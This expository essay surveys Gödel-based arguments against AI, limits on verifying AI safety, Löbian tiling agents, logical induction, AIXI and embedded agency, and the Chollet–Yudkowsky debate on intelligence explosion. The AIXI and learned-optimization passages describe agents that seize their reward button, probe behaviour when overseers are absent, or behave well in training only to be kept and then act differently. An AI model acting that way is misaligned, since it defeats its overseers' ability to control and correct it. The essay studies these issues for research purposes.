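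The philosopher C. H. Whiteley turned the argument against Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula," quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*. If Lucas asserts the sentence, he contradicts himself, and if he doesn't, it is true. Everyone except Lucas can assert this truth, but nobody would infer from this that other people's minds work on different principles from his.

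Another philosopher, Paul Benacerraf, concluded that a person may well be a machine but be unable to find out which one. Gödel was also more careful than Lucas. He held that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that nobody can ever solve. He believed the first but admitted that his theorem did not rule out the second.

Lucas's conclusion is also less restrictive than it sounds. He expected machines to outdo people in many respects. If a very complex one could deal with its own Gödel sentence, he would say that its builders had created a mind and that it was no longer a machine "within the meaning of the act." A risk writer could accept all of this, because a system that could outwit humanity would be no safer if it could not prove its own Gödel sentence or did not count as a machine.

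### Penrose's two arguments

Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He argued that mathematicians do not rely on any algorithm that they could know to be sound, that is, to prove only true statements. Chalmers agrees in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), and says that a defender of AI should expect this. If people follow a sound algorithm, Gödel's theorem implies that they cannot establish its soundness by their own reasoning alone.

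Penrose therefore had to show that people would recognize the algorithm as sound. He argued that they could see each axiom was true and each rule valid. Chalmers objected that an algorithm need not look like a list of axioms and rules. A neural network or a simulated brain takes in a statement and eventually outputs a verdict, and nobody can check its steps for validity one by one. Logicians can convert such a program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the program.

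*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a newer argument, which Chalmers thinks is much better. Suppose that a formal system F captures everything I can prove beyond doubt, or "I am F" for short. I trust my own methods, so if I am F, then F is sound. The larger system F′, which consists of F and the statement "I am F", must then be sound too, so its Gödel sentence is true. But I deduced this from supposing that I am F, so F′ ought to be able to prove that sentence as well. By Gödel's theorem it cannot, so I am not F. Unlike Lucas's argument, this one does not require me to examine F to find out whether it is consistent.

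Chalmers, with help from Daryl McCullough, another of Penrose's critics, argues that the mistake is being certain of one's own soundness. Suppose a sentence H amounts to "I do not believe H". If I believed H, I would know that I believed it, and so I would have contradictory beliefs. I can work this out, so I know that if I am consistent, I do not believe H, and H is therefore true. If I am also certain that I am consistent, I conclude that H is true, and so I believe H and am inconsistent. The contradiction arises without assuming that I am a computer, so Penrose cannot use it as evidence against computers in particular.

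Penrose (1996) replied that a reasoner can avoid the paradox by claiming certainty only about statements that a given computation will never stop, such as the statement that a search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes will go on forever. If the reasoner is a computer, H is itself a statement of this kind, because it amounts to the claim that a certain program will never produce a certain output. Otherwise, H need not be of this kind, and the contradiction disappears.

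Penrose's reply is better than most of his critics acknowledge. It shows that a mind that is not a computer could be certain of its own soundness without contradicting itself. But he also needs to show that human mathematicians have such certainty and are entitled to it, and a defender of AI can deny this.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott did deny it. The title of his 1995 review, *Penrose is Wrong*, begins with the star that Penrose used to mark unassailable truths. McDermott pointed out that nobody found the error in Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-color theorem until 1890. Penrose answered that such errors can be corrected and that he was concerned with an ideal of what people could in principle understand. He granted that it may seem "not unreasonable" to think that real mathematicians are computational although their ideal is not. That is nearly all AI researchers need, since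 they are trying to match real mathematicians. Penrose asked how a computer could even approach an ideal beyond computation, but a program can get ever closer to one without reaching it, for example by proving more and more truths of arithmetic, though no program can list them all.

AI researchers and logicians have rejected Lucas's and Penrose's arguments almost unanimously. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, and Hans Moravec were also among the nine people who commented on *Shadows of the Mind* in the journal *Psyche*. Russell and Norvig answer Lucas in their textbook with a sentence much like Whiteley's. Penrose complained, with some justification, that only Chalmers had dealt with his new argument, and that many critics had assumed it was flawed before looking for the flaw. But the critics did give arguments, and their main objection is sound. Penrose went on to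 propose that the noncomputational ingredient comes from quantum processes in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells, but without the argument from Gödel there is little reason to look for such an ingredient there.

### What the theorems of 2026 show

AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. In November 2026, work with AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had also released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem, each with a version for the proof checker Lean.

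These results do not refute Penrose's strict claim that no single formal system contains all the proofs that people could in principle recognize as valid. Lean is a formal system, and every theorem it accepts follows from its axioms, so no list of these theorems, however long, can show that he was wrong.

The results do weaken his reasons for the claim. In 1996 he argued that an algorithm capable of subtle mathematics could hardly have come from natural selection, since our ancestors never had to do such mathematics, or from deliberate construction. He thought a general, non-computational capacity for understanding was a better explanation. Developers have since trained neural networks on text and on problems with checkable answers, and the resulting programs do research mathematics. The networks make mistakes, but with a proof checker they can find and correct many of them, much as Penrose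 said mathematicians do. The Riemann hypothesis is the kind of statement to which he limited his argument, because it is equivalent to the claim that a certain computation never stops.

A program can also go beyond a given formal system, as Lucas thought only a mind could. Goodstein's theorem says that certain sequences of whole numbers eventually reach zero, though many of them grow enormously at first. The theorem has no proof in Peano arithmetic, but mathematicians prove it with stronger principles from set theory, and a program that uses those principles can prove it too. To support Penrose, someone would need a statement that people can prove but no machine can prove from the same principles, and nobody has found one.

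### Can anyone verify that an AI system is safe?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, uses similar mathematics to question whether anyone will be able to prove machines safe. Unlike Penrose, or people who now argue from complexity theory that human-level AI is impossible, he expects machines to surpass people. His *What Are the Ultimate Limits to Computational Techniques* (2017) considers people, programs and whole communities as verifiers of proofs. Each could be mistaken and so needs checking as well, which means that verification never ends in complete certainty.

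In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue that no program can tell, for every program, whether running it would harm people. They rely on Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If a harm checker existed, it could be applied to a new program that runs a harmless program P and then does something harmful if P stops. The new program is harmful exactly when P stops, so the checker could be used to find out whether P stops, which Turing proved no program can do in every case.

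The proof rules out only a checker that gives the right verdict on every possible program. A checker can still approve some programs and answer "don't know" about the rest. Anyone can see, for example, that a program that only counts to ten will stop. Engineers can write programs to be easy to check, and refuse to run any they cannot verify. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, did what its specification required.

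Large neural networks are much harder to verify because nobody has a precise definition of harm to put in the specification, and the networks were not designed to be easy to check. These difficulties do not come from Turing's theorem. Yampolskiy is right that absolute certainty is unattainable, but it is also unattainable for bridges and aircraft.

### Löb's theorem and tiling agents

An AI system that designs its own successor, as in Good's intelligence explosion, would have to do some verification itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). They describe "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very much like themselves, with similar goals, so that the pattern can repeat like tiles on a floor.

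Suppose an agent acts only when it has a proof, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same T but thinks faster. The agent can't work out all its successor's actions in advance. If it could, it would have little need for a successor. It knows only that the successor will take no action without a proof in T that it is safe. To approve the successor, the agent needs to show in T that whatever T proves safe really is safe.

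In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that restricts when the formal system T can prove that its own proofs are reliable. Löb's theorem says that T can prove "if P has a proof in T, then P is true", written □P → P, only when T can prove P itself. Gödel's second theorem is the special case in which P is a falsehood such as 0 = 1.

The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent in T to "if L has a proof in T, then P". If T proves L, it also proves that L has a proof, and so it proves P. T can represent this reasoning, so it proves □L → □P. If T also proves □P → P, then it proves □L → P, which is equivalent to L, so T proves L. It therefore also proves □L, and P follows.

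Let P be "opening valve 7 is safe". To trust its successor with the valve, the agent has to prove in T that if T proves P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, it can do this only if T already proves P. The same goes for every other action, so the agent would have to check them all itself. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle. Designers cannot remove it by adding an axiom that everything the enlarged system proves is true, because that system would then prove every statement, including that every dangerous action is safe.

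An agent can trust a successor that reasons in a weaker formal system. For example, an agent that reasons in T plus the axiom that everything T proves is true can approve a successor that reasons in T alone. But that successor would need a still weaker system for its own successor, and after a few generations the system might be too weak to reason with. An agent has the same difficulty even if it only wants to trust its own future conclusions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved.

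Chalmers adapted Löb's result to show that a reasoner certain of its own soundness will contradict itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff later treated the same limit as a design problem. No known citation or testimony connects their work with Lucas or Penrose, so it is not evidence that either man changed AI research.

### Logical induction

An agent might avoid the obstacle by settling for high confidence instead of proof, but standard probability theory does not cover uncertainty about mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, since a mathematical truth follows from anything. The laws of probability then require a perfect reasoner to be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. But someone who has not calculated the digit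 should presumably give the claim a probability of about 10 percent.

Garrabrant and colleagues, who worked at MIRI, treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30 percent. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profit from its prices while risking only a limited amount. Suppose shares in the claim that a given late digit of π is a 7 keep selling for 20 cents. A trader who sells one share for each of 1,000 digits collects $200 and pays out about $100. Because the trader could do this indefinitely, a logical inductor's prices must approach 10 cents, as long as there is no quick way to predict the digits.

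They proved that a computable algorithm can meet this standard. It learns to predict many mathematical patterns long before it can prove them, and it learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones without falling into paradox. A shorter paper, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues' *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), says that logical inductors "place strong trust in their own reasoning process", which an agent that insists on proof cannot do.

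However, the result did not solve the tiling problem. The algorithm is far too inefficient to use, its guarantees hold only in the long run, and it does not make decisions. Trusting one's future beliefs also differs from approving a successor's actions. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would tile. Their paper sketches some basic results for agents that choose the action with the best average outcome, weighted by probability.

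By then MIRI had turned mainly to warning the public and policymakers, and Demski had left. Today's AI systems do not choose actions by looking for formal proofs, so the Löbian obstacle as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described it does not apply to them directly. It is still unclear how a system that builds a more capable successor could be confident that the successor will share its goals. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats reasoning about oneself as one of several problems for an agent that is part of the world it is trying to understand.

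## Agents that are part of their world

Situated-cognition critics had argued since the 1980s that an intelligent agent is part of the world in which it acts. AI safety researchers arrived at a similar idea by studying AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect agent, and asking what it left out. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000.

### The formula

AIXI and its environment take turns. At each step the agent sends out an action a, and the environment returns an observation o and a reward r, which is a number. At step k, AIXI chooses its action by this rule:

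aₖ := arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that serves as a hypothesis about how the environment works. U is a universal computer, which can run any program. The condition under the last sum keeps only the programs that, given the agent's actions, output exactly the observations and rewards under consideration. The length of q in bits is ℓ(q), and every extra bit halves a program's weight. The square brackets add up the rewards from the present step to the last one, m. The alternating sums and maxima are a form of lookahead, like a chess player's. The sums weigh everything the environment might send back, and the maxima assume that the agent will choose the best action at each later step. "Arg max" picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

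Suppose only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen, one 10 bits long and the other 12. AIXI gives the shorter program four times the weight, or 80 percent against 20. The shorter program predicts a reward of 1 for pressing the left button and 0 for the right, while the longer one predicts 0 for the left and 3 for the right. Looking one step ahead, AIXI expects 0.8 from the left button and 0.6 from the right, so it presses the left. If it then gets no reward, the shorter program is ruled out, and AIXI presses the right button next.

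AIXI considers every possible program, which no computer could do. Hutter also defined a computable version, AIXItl, that limits the length and running time of the programs. Neither version can consider itself as a hypothesis, because AIXI is not computable and so is not one of the programs, and AIXItl is far bigger than the programs it examines.

Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to Alexei, a boy playing a video game. He sees the screen and presses the buttons, but nothing in the game can reach him.

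### The anvil problem

Suppose engineers connect an approximation of AIXI to a robot, and the robot finds an anvil it could drop on the computer that controls it. To predict the result, the agent runs its programs forward and considers what it would do at every later step. The formula places those later choices outside the programs, so no program can describe an event that takes away the agent's ability to choose. Even if the agent learns a great deal about computers and anvils, it will still calculate as if it will keep making choices after the anvil lands. If it has no reason to expect bad rewards, it may drop the anvil to see what happens.

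Yudkowsky had argued that this kind of flaw makes AIXI unsuitable as a basis for real agents. Bensinger (2014) defends the objection in *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue with a fictional supporter of the model. The supporter proposes punishing the robot slightly whenever it starts to lift the anvil. Bensinger answers that the robot would learn what its programmers think is deadly rather than what is deadly. It might also learn that punishments come only when a human hand is near the button, and so have reason to test what happens when the hand is gone.

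The supporter then proposes adding programs that can output a special symbol for death. Bensinger replies that AIXI prefers short programs, and a program that reproduces the past and carries on as usual is shorter than one that adds an exception for anvils. To an agent that has never seen it, the symbol would be as unexpected as "pineapple" after 6, 4, 2.

People have never experienced their own deaths either, but they see others die and assume that they are similar. AIXI cannot do this because it has no way to suppose that it is one of the objects it models. Bensinger thinks an agent needs "bridge hypotheses", beliefs about which physical thing produces its experiences.

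AIXI can represent its own end in at least one way, so the claim that it cannot do so at all is too strong. In Hutter's mathematics, the probabilities of the possible next observations and rewards can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If the probabilities add up to 0.97, the agent assigns a 3 percent chance to never receiving another observation or reward. They prove that such an agent treats death as a reward of 0 forever.

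Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally makes no difference to what an agent chooses, but it can change whether the agent chooses death. If life brings a reward of 0.4 per step and the designers subtract 1, life brings −0.6 while death still brings 0. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment will avoid certain death when rewards are positive and seek it when they are negative.

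They also prove that AIXI becomes steadily more confident of surviving, however dangerous its situation is, because each step it survives is evidence against the programs that predicted its death. It may still believe that actions it has not taken would be fatal, so in their words it learns that "it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal." AIXI can therefore represent death as the end of its inputs, but it still cannot represent that the computer under the anvil is doing its thinking. Bensinger's argument about short programs also still holds, because being able to represent an event doesn't make an agent expect it.

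### Emmy's four problems

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material. They describe four difficulties this creates, which overlap a good deal.

One problem concerns an agent that wants only money and can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. Its program searches for proofs about how much each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that the five would bring more, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Let P be the statement "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0". If P had a proof, the agent would find it and take the five. The first half of P would then be true, and so would the second, because in standard logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. The agent knows its own program,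 so it can prove that P is true if P has a proof. By Löb's theorem, P then does have a proof, and an agent that searches for long enough will find it and take the five dollars.

Some researchers suggest that the agent occasionally act at random to learn what each action leads to. This often helps, but a security guard who steals once on a whim learns little about how employers treat guards known to be thieves.

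Emmy also needs a model of the world that fits inside her head. A Bayesian reasoner, which shifts its confidence toward the hypotheses that predict best, is reliable only if one of its hypotheses is true. An agent smaller than its world may have no complete and true hypothesis. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only that it lands heads 40 percent of the time or 60 percent. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 60 percent by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. If the odds start even, then after ten more heads than tails the agent will favor 60 percent by about 58 to 1, though both hypotheses are false. Later tails will reverse this, and its confidence will swing back and forth forever. Making the agent larger would not always help, because the world can react to the model. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the route of an unfinished road whose builders will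 look at the map and then build something else.

Delegation becomes a problem when an agent builds a smarter helper, or learns so much that its later self is one. Tiling agents were an attempt at part of this problem. Demski and Garrabrant ask what it would be like to help a toddler achieve its goals. Some of the goals may make no sense, and an adult who asks questions in the right way can make the toddler seem to want almost anything. Even an adult with the best intentions would find it hard to say what faithful help would be. AIXI would not have such intentions, and if its programmers rewarded it by pressing a button, it would try to take control of the button.

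Finally, an agent's own parts can work against each other. An agent that builds houses might assign the stairs to a subsystem. If the subsystem is designed only to build good stairs, it may take wood that the roof needs. If it has to understand the whole house to avoid this, dividing the work achieves little. Such conflicts can also arise by accident, when an agent searches through many possible solutions and finds one that is itself an agent with a different goal. For example, evolution selected for reproduction and produced people, who want many other things.

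### Two ways of being situated

Nothing in the paper suggests a debt to the earlier critics. Its reference list includes no work by Dreyfus, Suchman, Agre or Brooks. Demski and Garrabrant mention the "classical symbol grounding problem" without citing anyone, and say they are interested in a somewhat different kind of model. On this theme they refer to only one philosopher, Thomas Nagel, who wrote about "the view from nowhere". They say it may be strange for an agent to think only in hypotheses that describe the world as if from outside.

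MIRI first called the subject "naturalized agency", in line with a philosophical project of explaining knowledge as part of nature, but changed the name because computer scientists kept asking what "naturalized" meant. The idea applies even to a program with no cameras or limbs, because the program still runs on hardware that an anvil can crush. On this evidence, MIRI did not engage with the situated-cognition critics, and the similar themes are not a sign that those critics influenced its work.

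The two groups also mean different things by being in the world. Demski and Garrabrant see it as a difficulty because it removes the assumptions AIXI's reasoning depends on, while Agre and Chapman see it as a help. In Oddly Influenced's *An interview with David Chapman about the offloaded brain*, Chapman describes the mismatched bowls in a graduate student household. People take a good bowl from near the top of the stack, wash it and put it back on top. Eventually the best bowls are at the top, though nobody planned this or even noticed it. Chapman thinks the meaning of an action likewise depends on the situation and on what the person is trying to do.

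An agent can be situated in one of these senses but not the other. Agre and Chapman's Pengi identified objects by their use to the penguin, but like Alexei, it was outside the game. A robot might have a complete wiring diagram of itself and know what an anvil would do to it, yet not realize that opening a window will scatter the papers on a desk.

The two ideas overlap on one problem, which Dreyfus kept pressing, of how an agent decides what to leave out. AIXI has no frame problem because it has unlimited computing power and can consider everything. Emmy can't, so she has to leave things out. Demski and Garrabrant come close to the problem when they say that an agent needs high-level models containing things like tables and chairs. But they ask how such models fit together with more detailed ones, whereas Dreyfus asked why a table should matter to the agent. His question seems to be missing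 from their list, though an agent with limited time would almost certainly need an answer to it.

### Chapman and LessWrong

Chapman later connected the older tradition with LessWrong, the forum that grew up around the Sequences, Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning. On his website, Meaningness, he reports "intense mixed feelings" about the claim that thinking is embodied, embedded and enactive. He criticizes rationalism, which he defines as any claim that there is an ultimate standard for correct or optimal thinking and acting, and which he traces back to the ancient Greeks. He still finds formal methods useful, and Andy Matuschak's notes on *In the Cells of the Eggplant*, Chapman's book on the subject, record that he considers abandoning rationality wholesale a disaster. He sees rationality as "a bag of tricks" and thinks the important skill is judging which trick suits a situation.

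Some LessWrong users replied that they already knew this. Drossbucket's *Metarationality* (2017), a sympathetic introduction to Chapman's ideas, quotes a commenter who found many mental tools in the Sequences, of which Bayes's theorem was only one. Agre had met much the same response to programs without plans. Others said Chapman was attacking somebody else and had not read LessWrong. The forum post *How can we stop talking past each other* rejects the second charge because he had taken part there for years. It suggests that he read the Sequences as proposing Bayesian reasoning as a complete system, while some members thought their field had no settled system yet.

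Yudkowsky gave the most substantial reply, in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (2018), which quotes an exchange between Chapman and the writer Julia Galef. Galef held that one correct standard exists in theory but that no single rule can approximate it in practice. Chapman wondered whether a standard that nobody can meet even in principle is of any use. Yudkowsky compared such a standard to the shortest path through a maze, which exists whether or not anyone can find it. A walker with a poor memory may do better to keep their left hand on the wall at every turn, even when the maze's owner truthfully says that the shortest path goes right, because breaking the rule once can leave them circling an isolated block of walls. But knowing that a shorter path exists may lead the walker to invent a better method, such as an app that maps the maze. Yudkowsky argued that the laws of probability likewise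 limit how well anyone can reason, as thermodynamics limits every heat engine.

This is a good answer to the complaint that unattainable standards are useless. Yudkowsky also conceded that some people mistake a favorite recipe for the law. But the maze in his example doesn't change, and the walker isn't part of it. The ideal is much less clear when road builders react to the map, or when an agent's reasoning about ten dollars changes which bill it takes. Chapman has also objected that Bayesians lump together too many kinds of uncertainty, including errors in the model itself. One reply was that each kind can have its own probability distribution. That may not be enough in the coin example, where the agent's trouble was that the truth was not among its options.

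Yudkowsky's own colleagues Demski and Garrabrant thus give Chapman some of his best evidence. But they think the right theory is still missing and want to find it, while Chapman doubts that there is one. Writers on LessWrong answered him with arguments, and neither side has settled the question.

### The theory and today's systems

Work on the theory continues. AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) is an interview about one attempt, which starts from a method for analyzing agents whose hypotheses may all be false. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) tested the most obvious fix to AIXI, which is to let the agent predict its own actions with the same programs that predict everything else. They considered an environment that repeats each action back, so the agent sees a 1 whenever it plays a 1. A person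 would soon notice this pattern, but Wyeth and Hutter proved that for some infinite sequences of actions the modified predictor never reliably learns it. They do not know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence.

Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 solves this problem in every environment that involves no chance. It also removes the shortfall that Martin and colleagues interpreted as the chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of a version of AIXI that MIRI researchers devised in 2015. This version uses an imaginary device that answers questions about machines that have the same device, choosing at random where a definite answer would create a paradox. The agent can then include agents like itself among its hypotheses, but it still needs unlimited computing power.

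None of this explains how to build or train a language model, and Demski and Garrabrant did not expect it to. They wrote that they were mostly not trying to connect their puzzles with particular failures of AI systems, and compared their work to science rather than engineering. The anvil problem in its original form hardly applies to language models, which have learned from human writing that computers break and that AI programs run on computers. But the models may not take proper account of this when they act.

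The problem of conflicting parts is most clearly connected to current work. Garrabrant also co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which is about what happens when training, itself a kind of search, produces a system that pursues a goal of its own. Such a system might behave well during training only so that its developers keep it, then behave differently afterward. This worry applies directly to neural networks, because developers select them for their behavior and cannot simply read off their goals.

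## François Chollet, the intelligence explosion and the ARC tests

With unlimited computing power, the theoretical agent AIXI could learn to act well in a very wide range of environments, but François Chollet doubted that anything deserves to be called general intelligence. Chollet was a Google software engineer who had created the programming library Keras. In his essay "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion" (2017), he argued that AI able to improve AI would not cause the runaway growth that I. J. Good had described. Two years later he published ARC, a test of what he thought machines lacked, and AI companies eventually competed to pass it.

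### The essay

Chollet thought believers in an intelligence explosion pictured a "brain in jar" that engineers could improve without regard to its situation. In his view, a brain works only with a suitable body, upbringing and set of problems. A newborn human brain in an octopus's body might never learn to use the eight limbs, because it comes prepared for grasping hands and eyes in a moving head. He claimed that children who grow up in the wild can no longer acquire language when they return to civilization. A potential genius born 10,000 years ago would have known a single language with fewer than 5,000 words and would never have learned to read.

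Chollet inferred that most human intelligence lies outside the skull, in books, computers, mathematics and science. People with very high IQs do not take over the world, so he thought their surroundings, not their brains, must limit them. In his view, civilization as a whole might one day produce an AI smarter than a person, but that AI could not build one smarter than itself any more than an individual human can. It would only add to what civilization was already doing.

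Chollet also observed that self-improvement is common and does not explode. Robots make better robots, and investors use their profits to make more profits. He considered science the closest observable thing to a self-improving AI, and he judged its progress to be linear, with physics achieving about as much from 1950 to 2000 as in the previous half century. In *François Chollet*, an AI Podcast interview, he accepted that self-improvement is real but said that when one part of a system gets better, another part becomes the bottleneck.

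Chollet also made a mathematical argument, citing the "no free lunch" theorem when he wrote that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence." This argument is largely separate from his observations about bodies and culture. The theorem is not about bodies, and even if it fails to rule out general intelligence, a machine might still need a long education before it could do anything useful.

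### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

According to the theorem, no problem-solving method beats chance on average over all possible problems. For example, three coin flips can come out in eight ways. Suppose all eight are equally likely and someone has to predict the third flip from the first two. Each possible pair of first flips is followed by a head in one sequence and a tail in another, so any rule for predicting the third flip will be right half the time.

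Yudkowsky answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that the theorem has no practical importance because the real world is full of patterns. His main example was Laplace's rule of succession, which predicts the flips of a coin that may be biased. The rule starts by treating every frequency of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After M heads and N tails, it gives odds of (M + 1) to (N + 1) that the next flip will be heads.

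Before the first flip, the odds of heads are 1 to 1. After four heads and no tails they are 5 to 1, so the next flip has a 1/6 chance of being tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails they are 151 to 76, or about 67 percent for heads. Someone who considers every sequence equally likely would still give heads a 50 percent chance after a thousand heads in a row.

The theorem applies to Laplace's rule too. Ten flips can come out in 1,024 ways, and the probabilities that a rule gives to these sequences have to add up to 1. The 50-50 rule gives each of them 1/1,024. Laplace's rule gives ten heads a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 10/11, which comes to 1/11, or about 93 times as much. It therefore has to give other sequences less, and any particular sequence with five heads and five tails gets 1/2,772, a little over a third of what the 50-50 rule gives it. Averaged over all 1,024 sequences, Laplace's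 rule gains nothing over the 50-50 rule. But where coins are often biased, it gains much more on the biased coins than it loses on the fair ones.

Other methods are more general still. If coin flips keep repeating HTT, Laplace's rule converges on a one-third chance of heads, while a person soon notices the pattern and predicts every flip. AIXI's method of weighting programs by their length would find any pattern that a short program can produce, though no computer can run it in full. One method can therefore be more general than another in an orderly world, even though none is best in every possible world, and the mathematics does not imply that humans are the most general.

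Yudkowsky is right about the theorem. Commenters made similar points in *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a LessWrong discussion of Chollet's essay. One of them rejected his conclusion but thought the essay had "pedagogical value".

### Octopuses, geniuses and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky answered the argument about bodies and culture differently, mostly by asking why it would not also apply to humans. He knew of nobody prominent who claimed that a mind could solve problems independently of its environment. But some minds can cope with many more environments than others. Evolution did not prepare humans for the Moon, yet they have walked on it, which no octopus could do.

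Yudkowsky allowed that a person might do badly in an octopus's body, but people have learned to fly airplanes and could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console. If an AI needed three days to master such a body, he argued, the delay would hardly matter. He thought Chollet had shown at most that a mind needs some experience, not that it needs a lot. Children who grow up without other people develop badly, he argued, because evolution had no reason to build in what human surroundings always supplied. Human vision also develops badly without light in childhood, but this does not prove that every visual system has to work that way.

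The reply to Chollet's point about geniuses is the best part. Human brains share nearly the same design, so the differences between them reveal little about what other designs could do. The smartest chimpanzees do not build rockets, and someone who reasoned from them as Chollet reasoned from human geniuses would conclude that no human could reach the Moon.

Chollet could answer that humans owe much of their advantage over chimpanzees to culture, since people with brains like ours lived for tens of thousands of years without building rockets. This is a good point, but it does not help him much, because an AI can start with that culture. Language models are trained on a large part of what people have written, none of which existed 10,000 years ago.

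Yudkowsky also argued that a single system could outdo the accumulated work of many people. He noted that Kasparov had once won a chess game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with the help of four strong players. He also cited DeepMind's program for the board game Go, AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed all human players after three days of playing against itself, without the records of human games that its predecessor AlphaGo had first learned from. But Go is a favorable case for a machine, because a program that has the rules can play any number of games against itself and determine who won each one. A program searching for a new medicine can't determine the medicine's effects that way.

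### How much do bottlenecks matter?

Chollet claimed that no complex system in the real world can grow exponentially. Yudkowsky pointed to the world economy, which has done so for a long time because people find ways around shortages. This refutes the claim as Chollet stated it. But an economy that grows by 3 percent a year takes over twenty years to double, so exponential growth need not be explosive. Yudkowsky added that some feedback loops run much faster than others, and that a nuclear weapon is not safe to stand next to just because it is another example of positive feedback.

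He guessed that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster while their computers stayed the same, research might go 50 times faster. If a share p of the work is thinking, and thinking becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. His guess therefore assumes that thinking takes up about 98 percent of the time. If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast thinking would only double their speed. They would probably switch to smaller experiments, as Yudkowsky expected, so the share is not fixed, and neither he nor Chollet had measured it.

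Chollet's evidence from the history of science went largely unanswered. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that science had not accelerated in recent times. He blamed human bureaucracies, which he did not expect to hamper a single AI, and left the explanation for another occasion. His reply shows that Chollet had not proved an explosion impossible, which was all he set out to do, but it does not establish that one is likely. (Chalmers had identified the same gap in 2010 when he asked whether a gain in intelligence would bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence.)

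The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave Chollet's essay a mixed verdict in *Quickies*, a blog post from December 2017. He called its use of the no-free-lunch theorem "not a promising sign". He found some valuable criticisms in the essay but nothing close to what computer scientists require before they call something impossible. He thought Chollet's certainty was as unjustified as Ray Kurzweil's near-certainty on the other side. He also wrote that the success of deep learning had made him take AI risk more seriously.

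Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone seldom gives a person great influence. He also agreed that tools are important, but drew the opposite conclusion. Because physics helps people build computers and computers help people do physics, he expected science to keep accelerating. Barak disliked talk of AI as a new species, yet thought there was a real chance that people would create a technology that destroyed them.

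### A definition of intelligence

Chollet turned from forecasting to measurement in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet 2019). He noted that the no-free-lunch theorem assumes all possible problems are equally likely, which is not true of the problems people meet in this universe. He compared intelligence to physical fitness. Fit people can climb mountains and swim across lakes, though their ancestors did not evolve to do either, but nobody is fit enough for the surface of Venus. He argued that human intelligence is likewise broad within limits, and that generality is a matter of degree.

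Chollet also saw no reason to treat human efficiency as an upper bound, and accepted that people might build systems more intelligent than themselves. These are large concessions, given his 2017 essay. Crediting his critics with them would be a guess, because he does not present them as a reply to anyone, and the four people he thanks for comments do not include Yudkowsky, Aaronson or Barak.

Chollet now complained mainly that AI researchers measured skill and called it intelligence. Developers can produce skill at almost any game by programming in knowledge of it or by supplying enough practice. The program OpenAI Five trained on 45,000 years' worth of play of the video game *Dota 2* and beat top players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions took only days to find reliable ways to beat it.

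On Chollet's definition, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills. For a single task, the measure is roughly

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

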